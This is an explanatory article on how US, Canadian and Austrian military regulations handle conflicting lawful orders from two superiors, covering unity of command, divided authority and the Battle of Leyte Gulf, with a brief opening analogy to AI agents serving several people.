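# Conflicting orders from two superiors: the military rules and their use for shared AI agents

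## How does a soldier come to have two conflicting orders?

Armed forces try to place each person under a single commander, a principle called unity of command, but people still end up with two superiors who want different things. Two orders conflict when both are lawful, they come from different superiors, and obeying the second prevents, suspends or changes the performance of the first. Several forces have a written rule that a person in this position must tell the officer who gave the later order about the earlier one, and obey the later order if that officer insists. An AI agent that takes instructions from several people in one team can face a similar conflict.

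Suppose a company commander orders a driver to collect ammunition from a depot. On the road, a major from another unit stops her and orders her to carry wounded soldiers to a field hospital. Both officers have authority over her and both orders are proper, but either the ammunition will be late or the wounded will wait. An organisation chart shows only one superior for her, so how she came to have two at once needs explaining.

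### What an order is, and when a subordinate must refuse it

An order is an instruction that the recipient has a legal duty to obey because of who gave it. Under article 19.015 of the *QR&O*, the Queen's Regulations and Orders for the Canadian Forces, every officer and non-commissioned member must obey the lawful commands and orders of a superior officer. Under a note to the article, "superior officer" includes non-commissioned members, so a sergeant can be one. A superior, in this sense, is anyone whose lawful orders a given person must obey.

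The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute on crimes by members of the US forces, sorts orders by their source. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints the relevant articles. Article 90 covers willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer. Article 91 covers orders from warrant officers, noncommissioned officers and petty officers, and Article 92 covers general orders, regulations and any other lawful order the person has a duty to obey. According to the US legal publication Lawfare, an order under Article 90 must go specifically to the subordinate, whereas a general order applies across a command or part of it. Under an older text of the Department of Defense's manual for courts-martial, a general order stays in force when a new officer takes command, until it expires or someone rescinds it, so a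 soldier can be bound by an order from a general who retired years ago.

Courts start by assuming that an order is lawful. Under *United States v. Hayes* (2025), a ruling of the Navy and Marine Corps appeals court (NMCCA), a court may infer that any order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his own peril. The order must have a valid military purpose, and the inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

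Under the Government of Canada's notes to article 19.015, a subordinate who does not know the law, or is unsure of it, must obey a command even while doubting that it is lawful. The exception is a "manifestly unlawful" command, which the notes define as one whose illegality would be obvious to "a person of ordinary sense and understanding". The two examples given are a command to shoot a member of the forces who has only used disrespectful words and a command to shoot an unarmed child. A subordinate who commits a crime by obeying such a command can be punished by a civil or military court. Both examples are extreme, so subordinates must still carry out a wide range of orders that they may suspect are illegal.

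The American test uses nearly the same phrase. Under Rule 916(d) of the rules for courts-martial, which The Orders Project also reprints, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. A military lawyer who recognises that a plausible-looking order is illegal therefore cannot use this defence, even if most people would have missed the illegality. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, subordinates must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked, but they are not expected to check every order for fine points of law. According to Lawfare, the Uniform Code does not define an unlawful order or make it a crime to fail to disobey one, however strong the professional norm, so the legal risk for a soldier who obeys is being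 punished for the crime he commits in carrying out the order.

None of this helps the driver, because both her orders easily pass the test. Nobody of ordinary sense would think it illegal to fetch ammunition or to carry the wounded, so she has a duty to obey both the company commander and the major. Doubt about lawfulness concerns whether one order complies with the law and can arise with a single superior, whereas her problem arises only with two. It would remain even if every lawyer in the army approved both orders. The Canadian regulations cover conflict between lawful orders in a separate article, 19.02.

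### Authority from a post and authority from rank

Two officers can both have authority over the same person partly because military authority comes from both command posts and rank. Under *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026), the U.S. Army's main regulation on command, officers exercise command by virtue of their office and assignment. Rank makes an officer eligible to command, within limits set by law, and between two officers of the same grade, the one with the earlier date of rank is senior. For example, a colonel between postings commands no unit but still outranks every captain. The previous edition, the U.S. Army's *AR 600–20* (2025), used the same wording on rank.

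When one person has the higher rank but another holds the relevant post, the one holding the post usually has authority. Under the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), the officer in command has authority over everyone attached to the command, "whatever their rank" (article 1025). Officers travelling as passengers have no authority over the commanding officer, even if they are senior to him (article 1031). The exception is an admiral eligible for command at sea, whose orders bind the commanding officer if the ship is not already a flagship. Under article 1039, a junior cannot give a senior orders by virtue of rank alone, but can do so when holding certain posts, including command of the ship or expedition in which the senior is serving. The article also lists sentries, who have authority over everyone on their post within the limits of their orders.

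Rank determines who commands when no post covers the situation. If a riot or a quarrel breaks out among naval personnel, the senior officer at the scene must assume command until competent authority relieves him, and everyone from the naval service in the vicinity must obey (article 1034). When units of several US services join or serve together, the highest-ranking officer on duty there who is otherwise eligible commands them all, unless the president directs otherwise (article 1060). These rules are a sensible way to fill a gap, but they also mean that a sailor who already has valid orders from her own commander can temporarily come under the lawful command of an officer she doesn't know.

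### The chain of command and officers outside it

The chain of command is the line of commanders through which orders pass from the highest authority to the person who carries them out. The U.S. Army wants the chain simple and direct, so that orders travel down quickly and with the least chance of misinterpretation. Reports and problems travel up the same line. Each commander delegates part of his authority to the commanders below him but remains responsible for everything his command does or fails to do.

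The chain of command forms a tree. Any two officers in it have a common superior, the lowest commander with authority over both. If two company commanders in one battalion give a soldier incompatible orders, their common superior is the battalion commander, who may be nearby. If the officers belong to different services, their common superior may be several levels up, at a headquarters where nobody knows of the soldier or the task.

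The Department of the Navy applies the idea in article 0106. A headquarters that wants to impose new administrative requirements on commands outside its own chain must first get the agreement of the first common superior of the commands affected. The Navy thus tries to settle conflicts over paperwork before the instruction goes out, but a major who needs a truck on a road does not have time to seek such agreement.

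Many people outside the formal chain of command have a legitimate say in a soldier's work. Some of these overlaps are permanent and routine. For example, an Army garrison commander runs a base's daily services. According to the U.S. Army, a director in the Installation Management Command rates the garrison commander's performance, and the base's senior commander adds a second rating. The senior commander commands the base, but the money and processes for most of its services go through the director's organisation. The Army suggests that the directors can be the focal point for resolving conflicting priorities, so it evidently expects some conflicts.

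When a ship ties up at a naval base, article 1028 of the Department of the Navy's regulations requires its captain to follow the base commander's orders on shared services such as security and fire protection, even though the ship is not under the base commander's command. A hospital ship has two commanding officers, one for the ship and one for the hospital inside it. The hospital's commanding officer is under the ship's, who normally keeps to military matters such as discipline, watertight integrity and overall cleanliness, and does not interfere with the assignment of the hospital's staff and work. But the hospital's commanding officer is responsible for its sanitary conditions, so both officers have a say in how clean the wards are.

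The sharpest case is the senior officer present. *The Senior Officer Present* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this officer, unless competent authority has named someone else, as the senior Navy line officer on active duty who is eligible for command at sea, is present in the area, and commands any part of the Department of the Navy there. Line officers are the part of the officer corps from which ship captains come. Where sailors and Marines are both ashore and the Marine commander is senior, the Marine takes the role. The senior officer present must assume command and direct the movements and efforts of all Navy Department personnel present whenever he or she judges that cooperation or some other need calls for it.

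Those people need not belong to the senior officer's own command, and may have just arrived with orders from an admiral across the ocean. Under article 0932 of the Department of the Navy's regulations, a junior captain who meets a senior one, at sea or in port, must ask permission to continue on the duty already assigned. Under article 1051, when a superior has assigned someone to a specific duty, other officers need that superior's permission to change the assignment. The senior officer present may change it without permission, but must have a good and sufficient reason and must report the change and the reason to that superior without delay. A diverting officer is one whose later order takes someone off a duty that another superior assigned, and the senior officer present may lawfully be one.

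The senior officer present must still respect the operational command of the officers who head the large unified commands, which combine forces from several services. A naval officer who heads such a command cannot use the position to take control of naval forces not assigned to that command (article 1060). Afloat, the senior officer normally stays out of the internal administration of other commanders' ships. Junior commanders remain responsible for their own commands (article 0937). If the senior officer present sends a captain to search for a missing aircraft, she still answers for her ship, and the admiral who gave her the original task still expects it done.

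### Four kinds of conflict

In article 1024 the Department of the Navy describes an order that "annuls, suspends or modifies" one from another superior, and also an order contrary to the instructions of the Secretary of the Navy, the civilian head of the department. The Government of Canada uses the single word "conflict". Between them these cover four situations that differ in what happens to the earlier order:

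- Nobody could carry out both orders. One officer wants the only truck at the airfield at noon, and another wants it at the port at noon.
- The later order cancels the earlier one. A lieutenant posts a guard on a bridge, and a captain from another company tells the guard to pack up and leave.
- The later order changes or delays the earlier one. A supply officer sends a driver out with fuel, and the base commander tells her to help clear the runway first.
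- A direct order contradicts a standing regulation. A regulation requires two signatures for the release of ammunition, and a commander in a hurry orders a supply officer to release it on one.

Delay is probably the easiest of these to overlook. The driver with the fuel may think she has no conflict because she intends to obey both officers by the end of the day, but the unit waiting for the fuel has planned its morning around it. The Canadian article depends on her noticing the conflict, because it applies when a member "considers" the later order to be in conflict with the earlier one. It is also broader than the Navy's article, which concerns an order from "another superior". The Canadian wording would also fit one forgetful officer who contradicts himself. That case is much simpler, because the officer who gave the first order is there and can withdraw it.

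An order that contradicts a standing regulation may also be unlawful. In the older text of the Department of Defense's manual, a general order is unlawful if it is contrary to the lawful orders of a higher authority, and it would be odd if a spoken order could do what a general order cannot. The Department of the Navy likewise forbids any directive within the department that conflicts with Navy Regulations (article 0103). So the commander who waives the second signature might be giving an unlawful order, at least if the regulation came from someone above him and he has no power to waive it. Yet in article 1024 the Navy treats an officer who receives an order contrary to the Secretary's instructions just like an officer with competing orders from two superiors. Both must raise the conflict with whoever gave the later order and may not simply refuse.

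The supply officer can still usually tell a conflict between orders from an order to commit a crime. If the commander tells her to skip the second signature, she has a conflict to point out. But if he tells her to forge it, anyone of ordinary sense would recognise that as a crime, and his order would be no defence if she obeyed.

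## Why do armed forces try to give each person one commander?

A subordinate loses time raising a conflict between two orders, even if both officers are reasonable about it. Armed forces therefore try to prevent such conflicts, mainly through unity of command.

### Unity of command and unity of effort

Joint doctrine is the guidance that the US services share for operations they carry out together. Its main manual on operations, Joint Publication 3-0, defines unity of command as all forces operating under a single commander who has the authority to direct them in pursuit of a common purpose. A general who is called the commander but must ask another general for trucks does not meet this definition. Unity of effort means that people coordinate and cooperate towards common objectives, even if they belong to different commands or organisations. An army brigade and a medical charity can have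 unity of effort after an earthquake, although neither can give the other orders.

US doctrine treats unity of command as a means to unity of effort and lists it among twelve principles of joint operations. NATO also has twelve, but its list starts with unity of effort and omits unity of command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes unity of command as the traditional basis of military command, in which one commander is responsible for a campaign and can reasonably expect to control the forces allocated to it. But many of the things a commander needs may now belong to other organisations with their own aims. The commander then has to align them behind a common purpose, and may have to negotiate guidance with them rather than just issue it.

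The UK government's *Doctrine bitesize AJP 01*, a short summary of NATO's most senior doctrine publication, still describes the older principle, unity of command, as important. I would guess that the two lists differ mainly because they were written for different audiences. An American joint commander can usually expect to command the American forces he is using, while a NATO commander has to borrow all of his forces.

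Doctrine is also weaker than law. The *Joint Publications Capstone Series*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page for the top-level US manuals, says that joint doctrine has counted as official advice since January 2019, and that the commander's judgment takes priority in all situations. A commander may therefore depart from unity of command for good reason.

A statute, by contrast, sets the top of the US chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing paper for Congress, section 162 of Title 10 runs the chain for military operations from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commanders of the combatant commands. These large unified commands each run US operations in a region or in a field such as transport. There are eleven of them, according to an encyclopedia article, *Combatant command*. The Chairman of the Joint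 Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, passes the Secretary's orders to their commanders.

### How unity of command became a principle

Generals believed in having a single commander long before military doctrine listed it as a principle. In 1796 the French government proposed to divide the army in Italy between Napoleon Bonaparte and General Kellermann. Bonaparte replied that Kellermann would command as well as he would, but one bad general was better than two good ones. The government dropped the plan.

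Lists of principles of war came into use in the early twentieth century, largely through the British officer J.F.C. Fuller. The US War Department published its first list in 1921. One of its nine principles was cooperation, under which commanders help each other but remain separate. By the time of the Army's 1949 field manual, unity of command had replaced cooperation.

Pearl Harbor was one reason for the loss of faith in cooperation. In December 1941, an Army general was responsible for defending the base and an admiral for the fleet inside it, and neither commanded the other. The admiral believed the Army's radar was fully operational, and the general believed the Navy was flying long-range patrols. Both were wrong, and no officer in Hawaii had the job of checking. After the war, a joint committee of Congress recommended unity of command at all military and naval outposts.

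The principle has a separate history in business. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who had run a large coal and steel company, set out fourteen principles of management in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). The fourth, unity of command, says that whatever the task, "an employee should receive orders from one superior only" (in the standard English translation). Fayol thought that breaking this rule undermined authority and discipline, and that the disorder grew for as long as the cause remained.

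He also described how well-meaning managers come to break the rule. A senior manager bypasses the foreman and instructs a worker directly to save time. Two colleagues or relatives run a firm together without settling who is in charge of what. Two departments have such vague boundaries, or such closely linked work, that each keeps giving instructions to the other's staff.

Fayol's fifth principle, unity of direction, is one head and one plan for a group of activities with the same objective. He distinguished it from unity of command because an organisation can have one head and one plan and still leave a worker with two bosses. The American military's definition of unity of command is closer to his unity of direction, since it concerns forces and objectives. Under that definition, a campaign can have unity of command because one general commands every soldier in it, even while two of his colonels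 give one driver incompatible orders. The general can settle the conflict, but having a single commander at the top does not prevent it.

### What one commander can do that two cannot

Suppose a transport company has ten trucks. One officer orders it to carry ammunition, which takes six trucks, and another orders it to carry wounded soldiers, which also takes six. Each order is sensible, and the company could carry out either one, but together they require twelve trucks. Neither officer could have found the problem by checking his own order more carefully.

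A single commander who wants both jobs done will notice that he is two trucks short and has to rank his aims. If he decides the ammunition matters more, he sends six trucks for it and four for the wounded, and some of the wounded wait. The decision may be painful, but it gives the company a plan it can carry out.

Two commanders can reach the same plan by talking, if they can find each other in time and agree on which aim comes first. They may well disagree, because each has a superior who will judge him on his own task, and the officer who gives up two trucks makes his own task harder to help somebody else succeed. If they don't agree, the choice is left to the captain of the transport company or the drivers, who know least about why either officer wanted the trucks.

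One commander can also find more resources. If ten trucks are too few, he can take two from a third task that neither officer knew about, or delay the ammunition by an hour because he knows the guns will not fire before evening. An officer with authority over only one of the tasks cannot make these trades. The definition of unity of command therefore includes authority over the forces as well as responsibility for the result.

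Having a single commander also makes it clear who is to blame when something goes wrong. If the wounded wait too long under one commander, his superiors know whose decision it was. With two commanders, the first can say that he never knew about the wounded and the second that he was promised six trucks, and both may be telling the truth. An officer who knows he will be held responsible for the whole result also has a reason to look for gaps between tasks beforehand, and nobody on the spot at Pearl Harbor had that reason.

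A single commander can still be wrong. He may rank his aims badly, and he may do so faster and more thoroughly because nobody of equal standing can object. Bonaparte conceded this in his remark about the bad general. The case for unity of command is that in war, where delay can do serious harm, one coherent but mediocre plan usually does better than two good plans that don't fit together. This is less convincing where there is plenty of time to talk and a bad decision would be hard to undo.

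### Dividing authority by subject

No commander can personally look after the movements, pay, training, food and discipline of a hundred thousand people. Armed forces therefore divide authority over a unit by subject and try to give only one officer the final say on each subject. Joint Publication 1, the senior US manual, defines four types of authority and a support relationship for this purpose.

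| Type | What the holder can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | Organise and employ the assigned forces, set their tasks, and direct operations, joint training and logistics | Only the head of a combatant command can hold it, and he cannot delegate it |
| Operational control | Organise and employ forces, set tasks and objectives, and direct operations | Does not normally cover logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training |
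| Tactical control | Direct the movements and manoeuvres that a particular task needs | Does not cover reorganising the force or running its administration |
| Administrative control | Manage people, equipment, supply, training, readiness and discipline | Does not cover the operational mission |
| Support | Receive help from another commander, and give that help its general direction | The helper keeps command of his own force |

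Combatant command includes operational control, which includes tactical control. A commander can therefore delegate a smaller authority and keep the rest. Administrative control usually follows a separate line of authority, from the Secretary of Defense through the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force to the units of each service. An American soldier abroad may well be subject to both lines of authority.

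Suppose the Army sends the transport company to a port overseas to haul supplies for a Marine division. The combatant commander for the region gives operational control of the company to the head of a joint task force, who gives a Marine colonel tactical control for the hauling. The company's own Army battalion keeps administrative control, so the battalion commander deals with a driver who gets drunk. The colonel can tell the captain to have eight trucks at an airfield by noon and choose the road, but he cannot break up the company, replace the captain or cancel a driver's promotion.

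On most days this works, because the colonel cares about the airfield and the battalion commander about the company. But one morning the battalion commander orders four trucks into the workshop for an overdue brake inspection, while the colonel wants all ten on the road. Both officers are acting within their authority, because maintenance is an administrative matter and hauling is an operational one. The captain cannot obey both, since sending four trucks to the workshop would leave only six for hauling.

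When authority is divided by subject, the captain still needs a common superior to settle conflicting orders, because neither officer's authority includes a rule for ranking the two subjects. Both lines of authority pass through the region, and the combatant commander's authority covers logistics as well as operations. He can therefore decide whether the brake inspection or the supplies come first, or let a subordinate decide. In practice, somebody much lower down would probably call the battalion and move the inspection to Thursday.

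NATO uses similar terms, but its member nations keep full command of their forces, including discipline. They transfer only part of their authority over a force to the alliance, under conditions on the force's function, location and time. According to NATO, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, its top operational commander, can use forces throughout his area if he has operational command of them. If he has only operational control, he can use them only for the plan that the member governments have approved, and must normally keep their structure intact. A commander cannot pass on more authority than he received, and can always change the conditions he attached when passing it on.

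Support is the arrangement closest to having two commanders. In NATO's version, a common superior directs one commander to help another of equal standing, and defines the purpose, area, means and duration of the help. The supported commander requests what he needs. The supporting commander has considerable freedom in how to provide it, but must report any shortfall and any conflict between the supported commander's objectives and the superior's directive. If the two cannot agree, the superior decides, often by setting priorities. The arrangement therefore relies on a shared superior who can settle disputes in time, rather than on a single commander for every unit.

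### Leyte Gulf, October 1944

The best-known case of divided command in the US Navy came in the largest naval battle of the Second World War. American troops under General Douglas MacArthur landed on the island of Leyte in the Philippines on 20 October 1944. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet, which carried and protected the troops, answered to MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast aircraft carriers and newest battleships, was there to cover the landing, but Halsey answered to Admiral Chester Nimitz in Hawaii. The two fleets' common superior was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee in Washington.

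Nimitz had ordered Halsey to cover and support MacArthur's forces, but had added that if an opportunity arose to destroy a major part of the Japanese fleet, doing so would become Halsey's primary task. To offer Halsey that opportunity, Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa brought four carriers, with only about a hundred aircraft, down from the north as bait. Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita was to take the strongest surface force, which began with five battleships and ten heavy cruisers, through San Bernardino Strait and attack the invasion shipping from the north. A smaller force would come through Surigao Strait to the south.

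On 24 October Halsey's aircraft attacked Kurita's ships and sank the battleship *Musashi*, and the remaining ships turned back. That afternoon Halsey signalled that several battleships, cruisers and destroyers "will be formed" as Task Force 34. He meant this as a plan in case Kurita came out of the strait. Halsey had not addressed the message to Kinkaid, but Kinkaid's radio operators picked it up, and Kinkaid took it to mean that the force existed. Halsey later explained to his own commanders by short-range radio that the force would form only when he ordered it, but Kinkaid was out of range.

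In the evening scouts found Ozawa's carriers. Halsey told Kinkaid that he was going north with three groups to attack them at dawn. Kinkaid concluded that Task Force 34 was a fourth group and was staying to guard San Bernardino Strait. In fact the three groups were all the ships Halsey had at hand. He took 65 ships north after Ozawa's 17 and left none at the strait. Kurita had meanwhile turned round again, and he came through the strait shortly after midnight.

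Kinkaid began to have doubts before dawn and asked Halsey whether Task Force 34 was guarding the strait. The question took more than two and a half hours to arrive because messages between the fleets went through a relay station on the island of Manus. By the time Halsey replied that it was not, Kurita's four remaining battleships and their cruisers were within sight of six small escort carriers, three destroyers and four destroyer escorts from Kinkaid's fleet off the island of Samar. Kinkaid's battleships had spent the night at Surigao Strait, where they had destroyed much of the southern force, and were too far away to help.

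The small ships attacked while their carriers fled and launched aircraft. Kurita believed he was fighting a much larger force, and he broke off after about two and a half hours. His ships' gunfire had sunk one escort carrier, two destroyers and a destroyer escort, and a suicide aircraft sank a second carrier later that morning. More than a thousand Americans died off Samar, and Kurita lost three heavy cruisers.

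By the usual count, the Japanese lost 26 warships over the whole battle, including all four of Ozawa's carriers and three battleships, and the Americans lost six surface warships. The invasion went ahead. Leyte Gulf was a great American victory, but it included a near disaster, which the participants started arguing about almost at once.

In his *Reminiscences* (1964), MacArthur blamed Washington for leaving the two key naval commanders independent of each other. Halsey wrote in his 1947 memoirs that the battle might have gone differently if he and Kinkaid had served under one command. Their argument has considerable merit. A commander over both fleets would have had to decide who was watching the strait, and could not have assumed that it was another commander's job. Kinkaid would not have had to work out Halsey's plans from a message meant for someone else.

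Samuel Eliot Morison, the Navy's semi-official historian, put more of the blame on Halsey. In *Leyte* (1958) he argued that Halsey had enough ships to deal with both Japanese forces and was wrong to take them all north. Several of Halsey's subordinates suspected as much that night. Reports that Kurita had turned back towards the strait reached the flagship, and Vice Admiral Willis Lee, who would have led Task Force 34, warned Halsey that the carriers were probably a decoy. The warnings did not change Halsey's decision, even though he and these subordinates were in one chain of command.

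Nimitz, Halsey's direct superior, had received the same message as Kinkaid and also wrongly thought that Task Force 34 had formed. Halsey's orders to cover the landing and to destroy the enemy fleet both came from Nimitz, and the order to destroy the fleet specified which task came first. On this evidence, divided command explains why nobody caught Halsey's error in time, but does much less to explain why he made it.

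Leyte also differs from the driver's problem because Nimitz and MacArthur did not give Halsey incompatible orders, and nobody had to disobey one superior to obey another. Each fleet did what its commander thought his job was, which left the strait unguarded. Two chains of command can therefore fail without creating a conflict that a subordinate could notice and report.

### Coalitions and specialists

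One objection to unity of command is that modern armed forces cannot achieve it. No government will hand its soldiers over completely to a foreign general, so each national contingent in a coalition also keeps its own chain of command. One officer also cannot understand medicine, law, satellites and fuel, so specialists in these fields will end up telling people what to do, even without formal authority over them.

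Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, had proposed replacing the single factory foreman with eight, each in charge of one subject such as speed, repairs or discipline, and each with authority over the same workers. Fayol admired much of Taylor's work but rejected this proposal. He thought that the foreman needed expert help, and that the experts could provide it without commanding his workers.

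Military staffs follow Fayol by dividing expertise among specialists while keeping authority with the commander. According to NATO, a staff often carries out control, the work of coordinating forces and checking that they follow orders, under the commander's guidelines. In US practice too, staff officers issue orders in the commander's name. When a fuel officer tells a company to wait for a tanker, he is making a decision that the commander has allowed him to make, and the commander can overrule him if the company objects. This arrangement becomes difficult when specialists belong to an organisation that the commander does not control, such as a civilian agency that runs the only reliable satellite link.

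For outside organisations, NATO uses a weaker arrangement called coordinating authority. Its holder can require several commands or services to consult each other but cannot compel them to agree. If they still disagree, the holder must refer the matter to the appropriate authority. For coalitions, NATO asks governments to tell commanders early about their national restrictions, so that they do not plan an attack around troops whose government forbids them to take part. Each operation starts with an agreement among the member governments, and NATO accepts that their determination may fluctuate as it goes on.

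With this reply, NATO concedes much of the objection, since it does not claim that everyone in a coalition has a single commander or that its principles are absolute. It limits what each superior can order, makes their restrictions known in advance, and names someone to settle any conflict that remains. The first two measures make conflicts less frequent. The third works well when the Supreme Allied Commander has told two commanders to support each other, because he can rank their operations. It works much less well when the only common superior is a committee of governments, which is unlikely to meet in time.

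## What must a subordinate do when a later order contradicts an earlier one?

Sometimes no common superior can decide in time which of two conflicting orders takes priority, and the person who received both must still act. The US Navy, the Canadian Forces and the Austrian army each have a written version of the reporting rule, which requires the subordinate to tell the officer giving the later order about the earlier one, and to obey the later order if that officer insists. The versions differ on whether the report must be in writing, what the subordinate may keep secret, and whether anyone must tell the officer who gave the first order.

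### The US Navy's article 1024

The American version is article 1024 of Navy Regulations, in the chapter on *Precedence, Authority and Command*. It begins with the duties of an officer who takes another off a task that their common superior assigned. He must immediately report this to that superior, show that the public interest required it, and put his own order in writing when possible. The same duties apply if he makes anyone act contrary to the common superior's orders, or interferes with the people under that superior's command.

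In this article, a "common superior" is the officer who gave the first order and who is above both the diverting officer and the person diverted. The diverting officer's duty to report therefore applies when he overrides his own superior. Suppose an admiral sends a lieutenant to inspect a fuel depot, and a commander who also serves under the admiral diverts her to investigate a collision. The commander must report to the admiral. If another commander of equal standing had ordered the inspection, the wording would not strictly cover the diversion, and the article would certainly require a report only from the lieutenant.

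Under article 1051, the commander would normally need the admiral's permission to change the lieutenant's assignment. If he has it, he has little left to report, so this part of article 1024 matters mainly when an officer acts without asking. That officer must afterwards justify himself to the person he overruled. Article 1024 does not define the public interest or set a penalty for a poor reason.

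When the commander's order reaches the lieutenant, she must show him the admiral's order, unless she has instructions not to, and set out the facts for him in writing. If he still insists, she must obey him and then report the circumstances to the admiral.

The commander's insistence counts only after he has received the lieutenant's account, but he need not give her a reason or wait for the admiral's view. The admiral's higher rank doesn't matter either, because the article refers only to the last order and to one from "another superior". The later order can therefore prevail even when it comes from the more junior superior. The lieutenant has to raise the conflict once, but she has no right to a second hearing and does not have to decide whether the depot matters more than the collision.

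The secrecy exception excuses the lieutenant only from showing the admiral's order, if she has been instructed not to. The duty to state the facts in writing has no exception, so the article, read literally, still requires her to tell the commander that she has an earlier order and that his would interfere with it. He then has to weigh his order against a task whose purpose he does not know. If the existence of the admiral's order is itself secret, the article gives no guidance, and the rules on classified information would presumably limit what she could write.

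Enlisted people follow a simpler procedure. A sailor must immediately tell the superior who gave the later order about the earlier one, obey if that superior insists, and report to the first superior "as soon as practicable". The sailor does not have to write anything down or show the original order, probably because a sailor on deck is unlikely to have a written order or anywhere to write a memorandum.

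Some of the other differences are harder to explain. Only the enlisted version sets a time for the warning and the final report, although an officer's delay could do just as much damage. Only the officers' version makes an exception for orders that the recipient is not allowed to show, and only it covers orders contrary to the Secretary of the Navy's instructions. A petty officer who knows that an order breaks one of those instructions would have to rely on the general rules about lawful orders.

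The wording of article 1024 dates from 1990, but the Secretary can change Navy Regulations at any time through a message to the whole service. A message in January 2001 changed articles on intelligence and funerals, and another in November 2002 replaced the title "commander in chief" with "commander" in several others. In December 2024, the U.S. Navy (2024) changed article 1001, on categories of officers. None of these three messages altered article 1024 or article 0907, the related rule for the senior officer present. MyNavy HR, the Navy's personnel website, lists 95 such messages for 2025, and its *ALNAV 2026* (2026) lists 14 through early April. None of their titles refers to a change to Navy Regulations.

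### When the senior officer present diverts a ship

The senior officer present can divert ships that already have orders, so the Department of the Navy requires some disclosure before any conflict exists. Under article 0906, every commanding officer must keep track of who the senior officer present is. The senior commander of each unit must tell that officer the unit's condition and, as far as its orders permit, what those orders are.

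Suppose a supply ship comes into port to load spare parts for a squadron at sea and is due to sail at dusk. The ship's captain tells the senior officer present about this on arrival. That afternoon a storm cuts off the port's electricity, and the senior officer wants the ship to stay and supply power to a hospital. He already knows what the squadron will lose if the ship stays, whereas the commander in the depot example might have heard of the lieutenant's inspection only after giving his own order.

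Under article 0907, the senior officer present may not divert a ship from a duty that another authority has assigned unless the public interest demands it. If his order conflicts with that duty, the captain must disclose her orders to him as far as those orders permit, so that he can give them due consideration. This is more flexible than article 1024, under which an officer either shows the original order or doesn't. For example, the captain might be free to reveal her sailing time and cargo but not the squadron's position.

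The senior officer present must also promptly report the ship's diversion to a common senior, someone above both him and the captain who can reverse his decision. Under article 1024, the captain must still inform the superior who ordered her to sail. The squadron's headquarters should therefore receive her report and a more senior headquarters should receive his, so if one message is lost, the other may still arrive.

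Article 0907, unlike article 1024, also covers the end of the diversion. The senior officer present must release the ship when he no longer needs its help. Without this rule, a captain who had properly obeyed the later order might not know whether she could sail once the lights came back on or had to wait to be told. The lieutenant has the same problem when she finishes with the collision, so she would be wise to ask about the depot when she reports to the admiral.

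A senior officer can also settle conflicts between other people. The senior officer present afloat commands a unit of the Navy's operating forces and is those forces' counterpart to the senior officer present. Article 0930 makes this officer the common superior of the commanders of the Navy's operating units in the area, except units assigned to shore commands, and responsible for matters that affect them collectively. Two captains who want the same tug at noon may therefore have a common superior in the same harbour who can decide between them.

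### Canada's oral warning

Under Canada's article 19.02, a member who believes a lawful order conflicts with an earlier one must point this out orally to the superior officer who gave the later order. If that officer still directs the member to obey the later order, the member must do so. The same procedure applies to officers and non-commissioned members. The Government of Canada's list of amendments to the chapter, which runs to June 2022, includes no change to the article.

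The Canadian rule is faster for officers because it requires them to speak rather than write. A Canadian lieutenant can raise a conflict over the radio in ten seconds, while an American lieutenant is supposed to write a note. But an oral warning leaves no record, and if something later goes wrong, the two people may remember it differently. The American lieutenant would have a copy of her note and, if the order could be given in writing, a copy of the order too.

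The Canadian wording also seems to require less information, since a Canadian subordinate must point out the conflict, while an American must state the facts. "Sir, I already have an order for this afternoon" might be enough in Canada, although it tells the officer almost nothing about what his order would disrupt. A sensible subordinate would give more detail, and a sensible officer would ask for any that was missing.

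The main difference is that Article 19.02 requires neither the member nor the officer who insisted on the later order to report back to the first superior. Other Canadian regulations require all members to report infringements of the rules to a proper authority, but a lawful change of task is not an infringement. The first superior may therefore go on believing that someone is carrying out his order, as Kinkaid believed that Halsey's battleships were guarding the strait. The member is free to call him, and most people probably would.

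### Austria's two reports

*§ 7 ADV Gehorsam*, the Austrian army's regulation on obedience as reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, gives a third version of the rule, in force since March 1979. If a later order from another superior would wholly or partly prevent the recipient from carrying out an earlier one, he must report the earlier order to the later superior and obey the later order if that superior insists.

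Under Austria's provision for urgent cases, a recipient who has neither the time nor the opportunity to report the earlier order must obey the later one immediately. The American and Canadian articles have no such clause. In both, the specific duty to obey the later order arises after the subordinate has warned the later superior and received a reply, so they do not settle what a subordinate should do if that superior has hung up and will not answer again.

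The recipient must then tell every superior whose order has changed, as soon as possible. The superior who insisted on the later order has the same duty, but only if he had heard about the earlier one. In an urgent case he may not have, and then only the recipient has to report. Unlike the American duty on a diverting officer, the Austrian duty applies even if the first superior is not above the second, but the second does not have to show that the public interest required the change.

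The second report takes little effort and protects against a common failure. A soldier just sent to a new task may be busy, out of range or too tired to remember to report, while the superior may have a telephone at hand. In Austria, a soldier reports that he has carried out an order only if the order expressly requires it. If nobody reported changes either, the first superior would assume that everything was going to plan.

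Under JUSLINE's *§ 6 ADV Befehlsgebung*, the regulation on giving orders, a soldier may demand a written copy of an oral order before carrying it out if the order concerns militarily important facts or plans, or if a superior has rejected his objections to it. The superior must agree unless the needs of the service prevent it, but a few keywords with the place, the time and his signature are enough. Reporting an earlier order probably does not count as an objection under this rule. But the regulation on obedience also lets a soldier object that the interest of the service urgently requires a change to an order. A soldier who thinks his first task is much more important can therefore say so and, if the superior disagrees, ask for the new order in writing. He must then obey it unless he has another ground for refusing.

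The Austrian text also covers what the subordinate may do with the first order. Suppose a later order delays a driver by three hours, so she can no longer reach the warehouse before it closes. If the delay has plainly made her first order obsolete and she cannot contact the superior who gave it, she may drop or change that order at her own discretion. She must still try to achieve what he intended as far as possible, and tell him as soon as she can.

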